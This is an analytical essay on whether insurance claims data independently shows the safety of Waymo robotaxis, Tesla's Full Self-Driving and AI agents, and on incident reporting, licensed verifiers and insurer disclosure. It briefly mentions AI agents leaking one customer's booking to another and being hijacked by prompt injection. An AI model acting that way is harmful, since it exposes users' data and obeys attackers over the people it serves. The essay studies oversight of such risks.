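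Crash records offer a partial check on the claims data. IIHS, the research institute that car insurers fund, analyzed federal crash data from 2021 to 2024, covering about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot reports that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The reductions in claims were larger, as expected, because IIHS counted crashes regardless of fault, including those that Waymo's cars couldn't have avoided. Federal rules don't require companies to report mileage, so the mileage probably came from Waymo, which would make the analysis only partly independent of the company's data.

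The most recent analysis is Waymo's own, which Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It found that over more than 270 million miles, up to June, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An earlier comparison with police-reported crashes found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles. The two analyses may define injury crashes differently, but the estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and Waymo has expanded to many more cities. This is reassuring because a good record in four cities might not have carried over to the rest.

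This evidence doesn't show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, average drivers would have had about 0.3 deaths over the study's 25.3 million miles, and about two over the 170.7 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025, which is too few to tell whether Waymo's cars do better. In January 2026, Bloomberg ran an article by David Zipper headlined "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers". That was reasonable for deaths, but there was already strong evidence on injuries.

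Claims also miss dangerous behavior that causes no harm. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so its insurers would have had nothing to record. The same is true when a stalled robotaxi blocks an ambulance, unless someone proves that the delay caused harm and makes Waymo pay for it.

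### Half price for self-driven miles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) works on highways and city streets, but unlike Waymo's product, it is only partial automation, so a human driver has to be ready to take over. The systems whose safeguards IIHS mostly rated poor are also partial automation.

Lemonade launched its Tesla policy in Arizona in January 2026 and later extended it to Oregon, Indiana and Colorado. According to Carrier Management, Tesla gives Lemonade access to vehicle data that distinguishes miles driven by FSD from miles driven by a human. This solves a problem faced by the Highway Loss Data Institute, whose pooled claims usually don't show whether a driver had switched the automation on. In October, Lemonade (2026) announced that it would also support Teslas with older computers.

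The 50% discount applies only to the charge for each mile. Grieve, in *This Auto Insurer Is Offering a ‘50% Discount’ to Customers With Self-Driving*, describes a price that one Arizona driver posted online: a base premium of $98.64, plus about 10 cents for each ordinary mile and 5 cents for each mile with FSD. For 1,000 miles, the driver would pay:

| Miles with FSD | Total bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
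| 0 | $198.64 | None |
| 600 | $168.64 | 15% |
| 1,000 | $148.64 | 25% |

Lemonade's chief business officer, Maya Prosor, told Grieve that some FSD users were saving 30% to 40% on their car insurance. At the Arizona driver's prices, a customer would have to drive at least about 1,480 miles on one base premium, all with FSD, to save 30% from the discount alone. The savings Prosor mentioned may come from customers with lower base premiums, or from comparisons with what customers paid another insurer.

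Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, calls the discount "marketing" and compares it to a shop that puts an $8 list price on a $4 box of cereal and then sells it at half price. This is hard to rule out from the Arizona figures. The driver who uses FSD for 600 of 1,000 miles pays $70 in mileage charges, the same as at a flat price of seven cents a mile. Readers can't tell from this total whether Lemonade thinks FSD halves the risk or has set a high price for ordinary miles and a low one for FSD miles as advertising.

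Other prices offer a rough test of Smith's theory, with mixed results. Some drivers said on online forums that they had saved money with Lemonade, while others said its quotes were much higher than their existing insurance. Teslas are also expensive to insure. Recamara, in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, cites an average of $4,149 a year, compared with $2,513 for all vehicles, mainly because of repair costs.

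### From Tesla's data to Musk's proof

Lemonade explains the price by telling customers that "Tesla's data shows" FSD miles to be twice as safe as manual ones, "so they should cost 50% less". It then lists Tesla's reported reductions in crashes: 52% overall, 14% on highways and 63% elsewhere.

On the day of the launch, Musk wrote on X that Lemonade had halved its price because FSD increases safety "so much" (Ashraf, 2026, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Backs Lemonade Halving Insurance Rates For FSD-Driven Miles*). Reuters called the price cut an endorsement of Musk's safety claims but noted that it was unclear what data Lemonade had. That caution had largely gone by September, when Phillips (2026), in *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile a Tesla*, told investors that an insurer had looked at the crash data and put "real money" behind Musk's claim.

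If Lemonade took its estimate from Tesla, the two companies did not reach their conclusions independently, and Lemonade's discount adds almost no evidence to Tesla's statistics. Suppose someone thinks it is as likely as not that FSD prevents crashes, and considers Tesla's report twice as likely to appear if it does. The report raises the odds that FSD prevents crashes to two to one. Counting the discount as a second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise them to four to one without any new driving data.

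Lemonade may have had more evidence than this. Its co-founder Shai Wininger said the company sees driving data "in extremely high resolution", and it might have studied Teslas it already insured. Wininger also made a narrower claim than Musk. In Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*, he says the 50% is the improvement in "you as a driver using this technology", not in the technology "driving by itself". A supervised system could justify the discount even if it would be dangerous on its own, because the driver catches its mistakes.

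Tesla has also given its own safety statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to a June Reuters report cited by Landes in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved*. The Dutch regulator approved FSD in April without publishing an independent analysis of crash rates. Such an approval can look like independent evidence of safety even if it also relied on Tesla's numbers.

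### What is wrong with Tesla's crash statistics

In May 2026, Reuters examined those numbers in *Why Tesla's AI trainers don't trust its self-driving tech - or its safety stats*, by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy. Carrier Management republished the article in full. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters, and ten said it amounted to misleading marketing. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions.

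Tesla's most damaging error was to count different kinds of crashes for its own cars and for everyone else's. It counted crashes in which an airbag went off for its own cars, but for the rest it used federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, redid the comparison using airbag crashes for both. Tesla had said that its cars traveled ten times farther between crashes when using FSD or Autopilot, an older and simpler system, but Benedetti found that the figure was about three times.

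Tesla has since removed Autopilot from the calculation and now says that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver, but it still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If that error again inflates the result about threefold, FSD cars travel about 2.3 times as far between crashes as the average driver, which means about 57% fewer crashes per mile. That is close to Lemonade's 50% discount, but it doesn't show that the discount is justified, because the comparison has other flaws.

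One problem is the age of the cars. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most brands have features that prevent crashes. Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025, which Collision Repair Mag quotes, suggest how much this could matter. Teslas driven without Autopilot had one crash every 993,000 miles, compared with one every 702,000 miles for American cars generally, which is 29% fewer crashes per mile. Swiss Re avoided much of this problem by comparing Waymo with recent models.

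Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the software was on at impact or had switched off within the previous five seconds. Federal rules require carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. Tesla's shorter window probably matters less than the airbag error. A car at 60 miles an hour travels 440 feet in five seconds, so most last-moment takeovers should fall within that window.

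Where drivers use FSD could matter more. They can turn it off when traffic gets complicated, and Tesla's data show that most FSD miles are on highways. Suppose FSD makes no difference to safety, and any Tesla has one crash per four million highway miles and one per million miles elsewhere. If 60% of FSD miles but only 20% of manual miles are on highways, FSD would have 0.55 crashes per million miles and manual driving 0.85, so FSD would appear to prevent 35% of crashes.

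In that example, a 35% discount would be sound business whether the software or the highway made the miles cheaper to insure. The threat of losses gives Lemonade a reason to work out what a mile costs, but not why it costs that much. An insurer's price can therefore be right and still be poor evidence of whether the software is safe.

Lemonade's page gives separate figures for highways and other roads, and they suggest that FSD reduces crashes much less on highways. If the figures are right, a driver who uses FSD only on highways gets a 50% discount for a 14% reduction in crashes. Lemonade may still make money on that driver, since highway miles are relatively cheap to insure.

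Tesla's own insurance business has been more cautious. When Lemonade launched its policy, Tesla offered customers who used FSD for at least half their miles a monthly discount of up to 10% on only some parts of their cover. If FSD prevented 52% of crashes, a customer who used it for half their miles would have about 26% fewer crashes, assuming those miles were otherwise similar to the rest. Electrek asks why Tesla wouldn't reflect its safety claims in its prices. This is a good question because Tesla pays for these crashes and has the most complete data.

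But comparing Tesla's 10% with Lemonade's 50% exaggerates the disagreement. At the Arizona driver's prices, someone who used FSD for 500 of 1,000 miles would save $25 with Lemonade, or about 13% of the bill. The two insurers' discounts are fairly similar as shares of the whole bill, and both are far smaller than the claim of "seven times safer" would justify.

According to Grieve, Tesla's insurance business gives customers a perfect driving score of 100 for every mile driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD). These scores can't serve as evidence that FSD is safe, because they don't depend on how well it drives.

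The newest figures are less favorable to Tesla. In a November analysis titled *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the commentator Motorhead (2026) calculates that Tesla crashes with airbag deployments rose 186% off the highway and 160% on it in the first nine months of 2026, and that crashes grew faster than miles. A rising crash rate isn't enough to support the title's claim. Miles off the highway grew from 36% to 42% of the FSD total between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, which would have raised the average crash rate even if the software hadn't changed. Still, Lemonade has promised to lower its prices as FSD gets safer, and it would be informative to see whether it ever raises them.

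### Defects that barely affect the price

The federal government has meanwhile been looking for specific defects in FSD. The software relies only on cameras, as NHTSA notes in its investigation of how FSD performs in poor visibility. That investigation covers about 3.2 million Teslas and includes at least nine incidents, one of them fatal. In March 2026 the agency moved it to an engineering analysis, a step required before it can seek a recall. NHTSA had found that FSD may fail to notice that glare or something in the air is blocking its view, or fail to warn the driver, until just before a crash. Another investigation concerns dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. As of May, NHTSA had four active investigations into FSD and Autopilot.

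An open investigation doesn't prove that FSD is less safe than a human driver. Lemonade's discount could be justified even if the investigators are right, because its price depends on what an average mile costs, and a failure that occurs only in fog or low sun may hardly affect that average.

Deaths can hardly affect the price either. Suppose a policy pays at most $300,000 when the insured car kills someone, and a defect in FSD causes one extra death every 100 million miles. If the death rate had started at the American average, the defect would almost double it but add only 0.3 cents a mile to the insurer's costs, which a price of five cents a mile might easily cover.

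Some of the cost of a defect may also fall on the carmaker instead of the driver's insurer. In 2025, a court ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a Florida crash in which a car using Autopilot killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla has appealed. An insurer like Lemonade has little reason to include such verdicts in its per-mile price.

Waymo's case is simpler because its cars have no human driver to share the blame. Someone injured by a Waymo will usually claim against the company, so its liability claims are a fuller record of the harm its software does to other people.

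### Applying the three tests

Swiss Re stood to gain from a favorable result. One of its executives said the research could "support widespread adoption" of autonomous vehicles, which would bring reinsurers new business. Chris Moore, the president of the Lloyd's syndicate Apollo ibott, praised Waymo for working on "public acceptance" of the technology. Both spoke as people who want driverless cars to succeed. But a reinsurer also earns money from ordinary car insurance, which could shrink if crashes become rare, so its interests are mixed.

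Waymo had a much clearer interest in the results. Gode, who runs Waymo's insurance, co-wrote the first study, so it wasn't an outside assessment.

Lemonade's interest is harder to weigh. It pays the claims, so it loses money if FSD is worse than it thinks, and Electrek wrote that Wininger was "putting his money where his mouth is". But the amount is modest. If FSD made no difference to safety, Lemonade would undercharge the driver with 600 FSD miles by $30 a month. Ten thousand customers like that, each driving 1,000 miles a month, would cost it $3.6 million a year. Hemenway (2026), in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*, reports that the company's operating expenses were nearly $192 million for the third quarter alone, driven partly by spending on sales and marketing to grow.

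Prosor told Grieve that Lemonade wanted to be first and sees the discount as a long-term investment in winning customers. An insurer with that aim might knowingly charge too little for a few years, and its willingness to bear the losses would then be weak evidence of what it thinks of the software. Lemonade may also have benefited immediately from the launch, since its shares were up 8% that day, although Ashraf doesn't establish that the announcement was the cause.

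Waymo has limited control over the data. Swiss Re had to rely on Waymo for at least some of the mileage and claims information, but Waymo can't decide whether an injured cyclist makes a claim, and the benchmark comes from hundreds of thousands of claims against other people. To distort the result, Waymo would have had to conceal claims that the claimants, their lawyers and its insurers knew about.

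Tesla has more control over Lemonade's evidence. Its software determines which miles count as FSD miles, and the company could withdraw the access that gives Lemonade an advantage over other insurers. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 that Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts crash details in its mandatory reports (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be missing from its statistics.

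Lemonade's claims data could correct that last problem, because a customer with a wrecked car will contact the insurer whether or not the car sent its data. Lemonade would know about the crash and what it cost, though it might still have to ask Tesla whether FSD had been on.

The largest difference is how much outsiders can check. Waymo and Swiss Re published their method and the number of claims, described both open injury claims, and submitted the paper to a journal. Outsiders can't rebuild the benchmark without Swiss Re's records, but IIHS tested the general conclusion with different data, and anyone can recalculate the uncertainty, as in the table above.

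Lemonade has published nothing comparable. On its second-quarter call, Lemonade (2026) listed the measures it reports to investors, including several loss ratios but none for self-driven miles. Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability* gives a loss ratio of 76% for all of Lemonade's car insurance in the third quarter of 2025, before the Tesla policy existed. A year later, *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reported that the whole company's loss ratio was rising. That ratio also covers home, renters and pet insurance, so its rise is not evidence against FSD. Insurers generally have to file car insurance rates with state regulators, and Lemonade's filings may explain how it arrived at 50%, but its page for customers cites only Tesla's figures.

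Lemonade could find out fairly quickly whether its discount is right. Swiss Re's city benchmark implies about four liability claims per million miles of human driving. If FSD halves that rate, an insurer would need about 11 million miles with FSD and 11 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 1,900 customers who each drove 6,000 miles with FSD and 6,000 without it would cover that distance in a year. Lemonade would need more customers in places with fewer claims, and it would have to compare highway miles with highway miles, which its detailed driving data should allow. It has about 3.5 million customers across all its products, so a few thousand Tesla drivers is plausible. The result would be the first evidence about FSD from an insurer's own claims.

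## Ways to make insurer evidence more independent

Every insurer that covers AI, including Lemonade, can decide whether anyone outside the company sees its claims data. Some proposals would give the public a second source of evidence to compare with the insurer's. Others would change who inspects AI systems, who owns the insurer, or what the insurer must publish.

### Voluntary and mandatory incident reports

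AIUC's July 2026 report recommends a voluntary, anonymized database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. It would be modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it and get some protection from punishment, and the system removes identifying details. CSIS says pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of these near-miss reports a year, which regulators would otherwise never see.

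An AI version could capture failures that never lead to an insurance claim. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that "did or could have" caused harm, so near misses count. If a filter stops the airline's agent from showing one passenger another's booking, the airline could report both the agent's error and how the filter caught it. Sorting so many reports may not take a large staff. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, after researchers refined its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 classified incidents about as consistently as human reviewers agreed with each other.

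Voluntary reports are much better for learning how systems fail than how often. Suppose a careful airline has 50 incidents, notices nearly all of them and reports 40, while a careless one has 400, notices 50 and reports five. The database would hold eight times as many reports from the safer airline. Anonymity would also prevent anyone from checking whether companies with an AIUC-1 certificate have fewer incidents than others. The form could ask whether the system was certified without asking for the company's name, but the assessed company would still decide what to report.

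Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports because insurers failed for two decades to assemble good data on cyberattacks. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, makes a related case in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. McGregor says people trust aviation more because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is "on a per mile basis". Without such figures, the public will blame even the most responsible AI company for harm done by the least responsible one, so careful companies have a selfish reason to support mandatory reporting.

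Just as calculating a per-mile accident rate for cars requires mileage, calculating an incident rate for AI agents requires a count of the conversations or transactions they handled. Companies would have to report that count, which few proposals discuss in detail. The dates of incidents also matter. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of the incidents the database added this summer came from older reporting, so a quarter with many new entries may not have had many incidents.

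An Illinois law signed in July 2026 already requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This takes the decision to report away from the developer, at least for incidents that clearly meet the definition. But the law wouldn't apply to the airline, which uses a model but doesn't develop one, or to most companies that buy AI insurance. Three days is also enough time to establish that something went wrong but often not why, so the cause would have to come in a later report, after lawyers had become involved.

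CSIS proposes voluntary reports for routine incidents and mandatory reports for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would also keep reports out of lawsuits and exempt them from public records requests. As a result, companies would probably be more candid, but outsiders couldn't check the reports. Regulators could adopt the compromise that Schwarcz and colleagues proposed for cyber breaches by publishing standard facts about each severe incident while protecting the company's own analysis.

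CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than software vulnerabilities, since attackers learn nothing useful from a hallucinated medical code. That is true of hallucinations, but a full report of a prompt injection might contain the message that hijacked the agent, so some details would have to wait until companies had fixed the flaw.

Even with a reporting law, AI's role in an incident will go unreported if nobody knows about it. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a criminal who uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code that exploits it. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

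### Licensed verifiers

A second proposal is the independent verification organization, a private body that checks AI systems against measurable standards under a government license. CSIS recommends it as the most direct remedy for insurers' ignorance of what their customers do. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored the CSIS paper, which discloses the sponsorship. Fathom also sponsored California's bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and a Fathom representative testified for Ohio's. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no corporate donations, including from AI laboratories. It therefore has no obvious financial reason to want lenient verifiers, but it does want its idea to succeed, so the CSIS paper it sponsored is not a neutral source on the idea's critics.

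Connecticut has passed the idea into law twice. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) would have started a pilot on July 1, 2027, the date CSIS gives. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) repealed that version and replaced it with a pilot that runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers, and AI companies can choose whether to take part.

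Connecticut's act asks prospective verifiers to submit their own policies for avoiding conflicts of interest, and it lets the commissioner remove a verifier that isn't an independent third party. It doesn't forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in, or work for, the companies they check, although CSIS writes that both Connecticut and Ohio have this ban.

The verifiers also have more say over the standards than CSIS and Fathom suggest. Under the act, each applicant to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, whereas CSIS and Fathom both say that the state sets the safety goals and the verifiers work out how to test for them. The repealed version required the department to sign an agreement with each verifier that fixed minimum standards for verification, but the current version leaves the verifier to set them. A verifier could therefore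 attract customers by proposing an easy target unless the department rejected it, and the department has to run the program "within available appropriations".

However, the commissioner can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was meant to prevent and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. AIUC faces no comparable penalty from a public body today. Verifiers must also share data with the department and report to it every year. The act requires companies to take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public" but doesn't list what they must publish, so it is less clear what the public will see.

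The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. That is too soon to learn whether verified models injure fewer people, but the department could count how many applicants each verifier rejected, which would be a useful early sign of whether any of them is strict.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* is tougher on conflicts of interest. It includes the ban on shares and employment, has the attorney general license the verifiers, and requires records to be kept for ten years. According to an official analysis from the Ohio General Assembly, the attorney general could also reject material changes to a verifier's plan. But the bill hasn't become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists committee hearings on March 3 and 11, 2026, and CSIS found the bill still in committee in early August. If it doesn't pass before the 2025–2026 session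 ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, it creates a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1 and sets requirements for verifiers' expertise. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which auditors must be registered to carry out the audits the law covers. CIO Dive reports that the registry will have standards for independence. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

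A federal discussion draft released in June would do more to address who controls the data. Companies that develop cutting-edge models and have over $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and every six months after that. They would have to give the verifier unredacted documents, subject to protections for trade secrets. The verifier would report any weakness it found, and each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

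Even there, the developer would choose and pay the verifier. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects, much as Zeltser does to AIUC, that this repeats the mistake made with credit rating agencies, because developers could shop around for a lenient verifier. CSIS replies that verifiers, unlike those agencies, will have a public license to lose and can't own shares in their customers. The license should help, but the ban on shares, where it exists, doesn't address Weil's concern about fees, because a verifier that fails a developer's model still loses a customer. Legislators could deal with this by having the licensing agency assign verifiers or by paying them from a common fund, but neither the Connecticut act nor CSIS's account of the Ohio bill includes such a rule.

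### Why legal protection could make verifiers lenient

Ohio's bill would give companies a strong incentive to volunteer for verification. If a verified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that the company isn't liable. According to CSIS, the victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or hid risks discovered later.

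Suppose a company's delivery robots injure 20 people a year, at $20,000 per injury, for a total of $400,000. If the presumption defeats three-quarters of the claims, passing verification would save the company $300,000 a year. A strict verifier would pass the robots 60% of the time and a lenient one 95% of the time, so the company's expected savings would be $180,000 with the strict verifier and $285,000 with the lenient one. The company would therefore pay up to $105,000 more for the lenient verifier.

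Customers can stop valuing a certificate that is too easy to get, but a court has to apply the presumption no matter which licensed verifier granted it. A lenient verifier's product therefore keeps its full value until the state revokes its license.

The presumption would also make the insurance data misleading. The robots would still injure 20 people a year, but the carrier would pay five claims instead of 20. Someone comparing verified robots with unverified ones would find 75% fewer paid claims and might conclude that verification had made the robots much safer.

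CSIS's last answer to Weil is that an insurer relying on a verifier still has its own money at stake. But under a rule like Ohio's, the insurer in this example saves $300,000 when its customer passes, even if the robots are no safer, so it too would have good reason to recommend the lenient verifier.

Connecticut's protection is much weaker. When a private party sues over an injury or property damage, a company can show the court its verification, but only for the risk the verifier checked. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and a company that acted recklessly or misled its verifier loses this protection. California's bill started out closer to Ohio's. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave certified systems immunity from civil suits. Xinhua's summary of the signed law mentions no immunity, which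 suggests that legislators removed it.

CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner encourage carriers to charge less for verified AI systems. This seems safer than a legal presumption, because a carrier that gave discounts for worthless verification would lose money on the claims.

### Captives, mutuals and joint underwriting

An insurer's ownership can also create conflicts of interest. A captive is an insurer that a business sets up to insure itself. Google and Microsoft already have them. Trout notes that captives save their parent companies money, let them tailor their cover and require them to share less information. A captive would provide almost no useful evidence about its parent's AI, because the company would be assessing itself and could keep the results private.

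Trout wants governments to require the few frontier AI companies to carry insurance against specific catastrophes, with policies of perhaps $2 billion or more, and to bar them from using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell that much. Those Trout spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million.

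Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, in this case the AI developers. It would charge each member according to its risk, return any surplus, and could borrow engineers from the members. If the developers refused, the government could form a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers must share the risk. Trout expects this arrangement to bring higher premiums and more hostile relations but still considers it "an excellent second best".

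The table compares the three, assuming that five developers own equal shares of the mutual.

| | Owners | Who pays if developer A causes a $500 million loss | Who is embarrassed if all five models share a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | Developer A | A | Its owner |
| Mutual | The five developers | A pays $100 million and the other four $400 million | All of its owners |
| Joint underwriting association | Insurance companies | The insurers | Its customers |

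### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power uses both a mutual insurer and joint underwriting. In the 1950s private insurers wouldn't cover reactors on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act, each operator now buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute to a second fund, and the federal government backs both.

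American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting company, provides the first layer of insurance and inspects and rates each nuclear plant. Its staff include nuclear engineers, and a utility can't substitute a questionnaire for an inspection. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout gives insurers a good share of the credit. They probably deserve some, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants, and nobody has separated the two effects.

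The second layer gives operators a reason to watch one another. AIUC's July report sketches an AI equivalent, with about $500 million of private cover per company and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, a disaster at one of them could cost each of the others $4 billion.

The mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages. Its members pay for these losses themselves, so they gain little from pretending that a plant is in good condition. Trout's AI mutual would instead cover harm to the public. In nuclear power, the insurer-owned pool provides most of that coverage, so the precedent supports joint underwriting more directly than it supports a mutual for AI developers.

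Nuclear insurers also don't have to convince the public. Their ratings influence premiums and repairs, while a government agency licenses the reactors and publishes its own findings. AI has no equivalent agency, so the public would rely much more on what the insurer chose to release.

### Is a mutual independent enough?

Trout argues that a mutual can stand up to its policyholders because no single policyholder controls its board. This is fairly convincing when the mutual is judging one developer against another. Suppose a mutual has five members, and one of them, developer A, cuts back its monitoring, which raises the mutual's expected losses by $50 million a year. If premiums stayed equal, the other four members would pay $40 million of that. They employ people who understand A's technology, and they have good reason to demand that A restore the monitoring or pay more. Trout also finds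 that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

The argument fails when the members' interests coincide. If the mutual's engineers discovered that all five models could be prompted to help with a cyberattack, the members would want to fix the problem, but publishing it could lose them all customers and bring stricter laws. The four companies that had policed A would then side with A, and the finding could stay private without anyone controlling the board. Mutuals' record of preventing losses doesn't show that they would publish such findings, since an insurer can prevent losses well and still keep what it learns private. Carmakers would have had the same incentive to withhold findings if they, rather than car insurers, had funded IIHS.

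Trout's paper contains another reason for doubt. Under the usual negligence rule, courts ask whether a company took the precautions that are normal in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can keep liability down by keeping those norms low. If one developer adopted a better safeguard, the others would look careless, and Trout acknowledges that a monopoly insurer might oppose the improvement for that reason. A mutual of the leading AI developers would almost certainly be a monopoly. Trout proposes strict liability, under which those norms wouldn't matter.

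Established members might also abuse a mutual by overcharging a new competitor or using its inspection reports to learn its methods. Federal law already forbids a mutual from arbitrarily excluding a company, but a high premium is harder to challenge than a refusal.

Trout may be right to rank the mutual first for preventing disasters, but a joint underwriting association should probably rank above it as a source of public evidence about how dangerous AI is. The association's owners, unlike the mutual's, don't sell AI models, and they would lose money if they underestimated the danger. They might exaggerate it to justify high premiums, though, and with no rival insurer to undercut them, only published data would expose the exaggeration. A mutual's evidence could be more independent if outsiders held some of the board seats and its charter required it to publish its inspection results, but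 Trout doesn't make either a condition.

### What to publish with a safety claim

An insurer could make its evidence much easier to judge without changing its owners or waiting for a new law. Suppose it announces that none of the 300 AI agents it insures caused a loss this year. A reader would learn far more from a version like this:

- The 300 policies add up to 180 policy-years, because many started in the summer.
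- Customers reported 12 incidents. Seven cost less than the deductible, the insurer refused two claims because of exclusions, and three claims are still open.
- 60% of the agents run on models from one developer.
- The customers supplied the usage figures, and nobody audited them.
- The insurer earns fees for certifying the agents, and the model developer owns 5% of its shares.

The announcement and the list are both true. But 180 policy-years without a loss only put the 95% upper bound on the loss rate at about 1.7% a year, and the three open claims could still result in losses.

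Refused claims belong on the list because there can be many of them. CSIS reports that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. An insurer that counted only the claims it paid would leave all of those out.

CSIS and AIUC's report both recommend that insurers state whether each policy covers or excludes AI losses. Lloyd's told its syndicates to do this for cyber losses from 2019, and it phased in the requirement for all types of insurance from January 2020. CSIS would also have state regulators compile the AI exclusions they have approved into a national map, which would be cheap because the states already hold the filings. This would help outsiders interpret a low number of claims, though it wouldn't reduce anyone's stake in a favorable result.

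Disclosure has to be routine to be of much use as evidence. Suppose 20 insurers have equally risky customers and each expects three losses a year. Each has about a 5% chance of having no losses, so in a typical year one insurer will have a perfect record by luck. If insurers publish only good news, the public will hear from that one. Requiring every insurer to report every year in the same format would prevent this.

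The objections to publishing more are partly sound. Transcripts of an airline's conversations contain passengers' names and travel plans, and an agent's instructions may be a trade secret. A young insurer may also have so few customers that a single large claim would identify the company that made it. Publishing ranges instead of exact figures protects customers but is less precise. If an insurer reports only that it has between 100 and 500 policy-years without a loss, the upper bound on the yearly loss rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 3%.

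Researchers could instead work with the full records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their results. The federal draft would give verifiers similar access to developers' documents. The insurer shouldn't be able to veto the findings or choose only friendly researchers. Otherwise, the arrangement would mostly let the insurer benefit from the researchers' reputation.

The hardest objection to disclosure is legal risk, because a frank account of why an agent failed could help the victim sue the insurer's own customer. Counts of claims and policy-years carry little such risk, so regulators could require those first and leave written explanations to the incident databases. State regulators already publish premiums and loss ratios for large cyber insurers and could ask for the same figures on AI, with policy-years added. Small AI insurers would probably resist, because competitors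 and investors could see from the figures how few customers they have.
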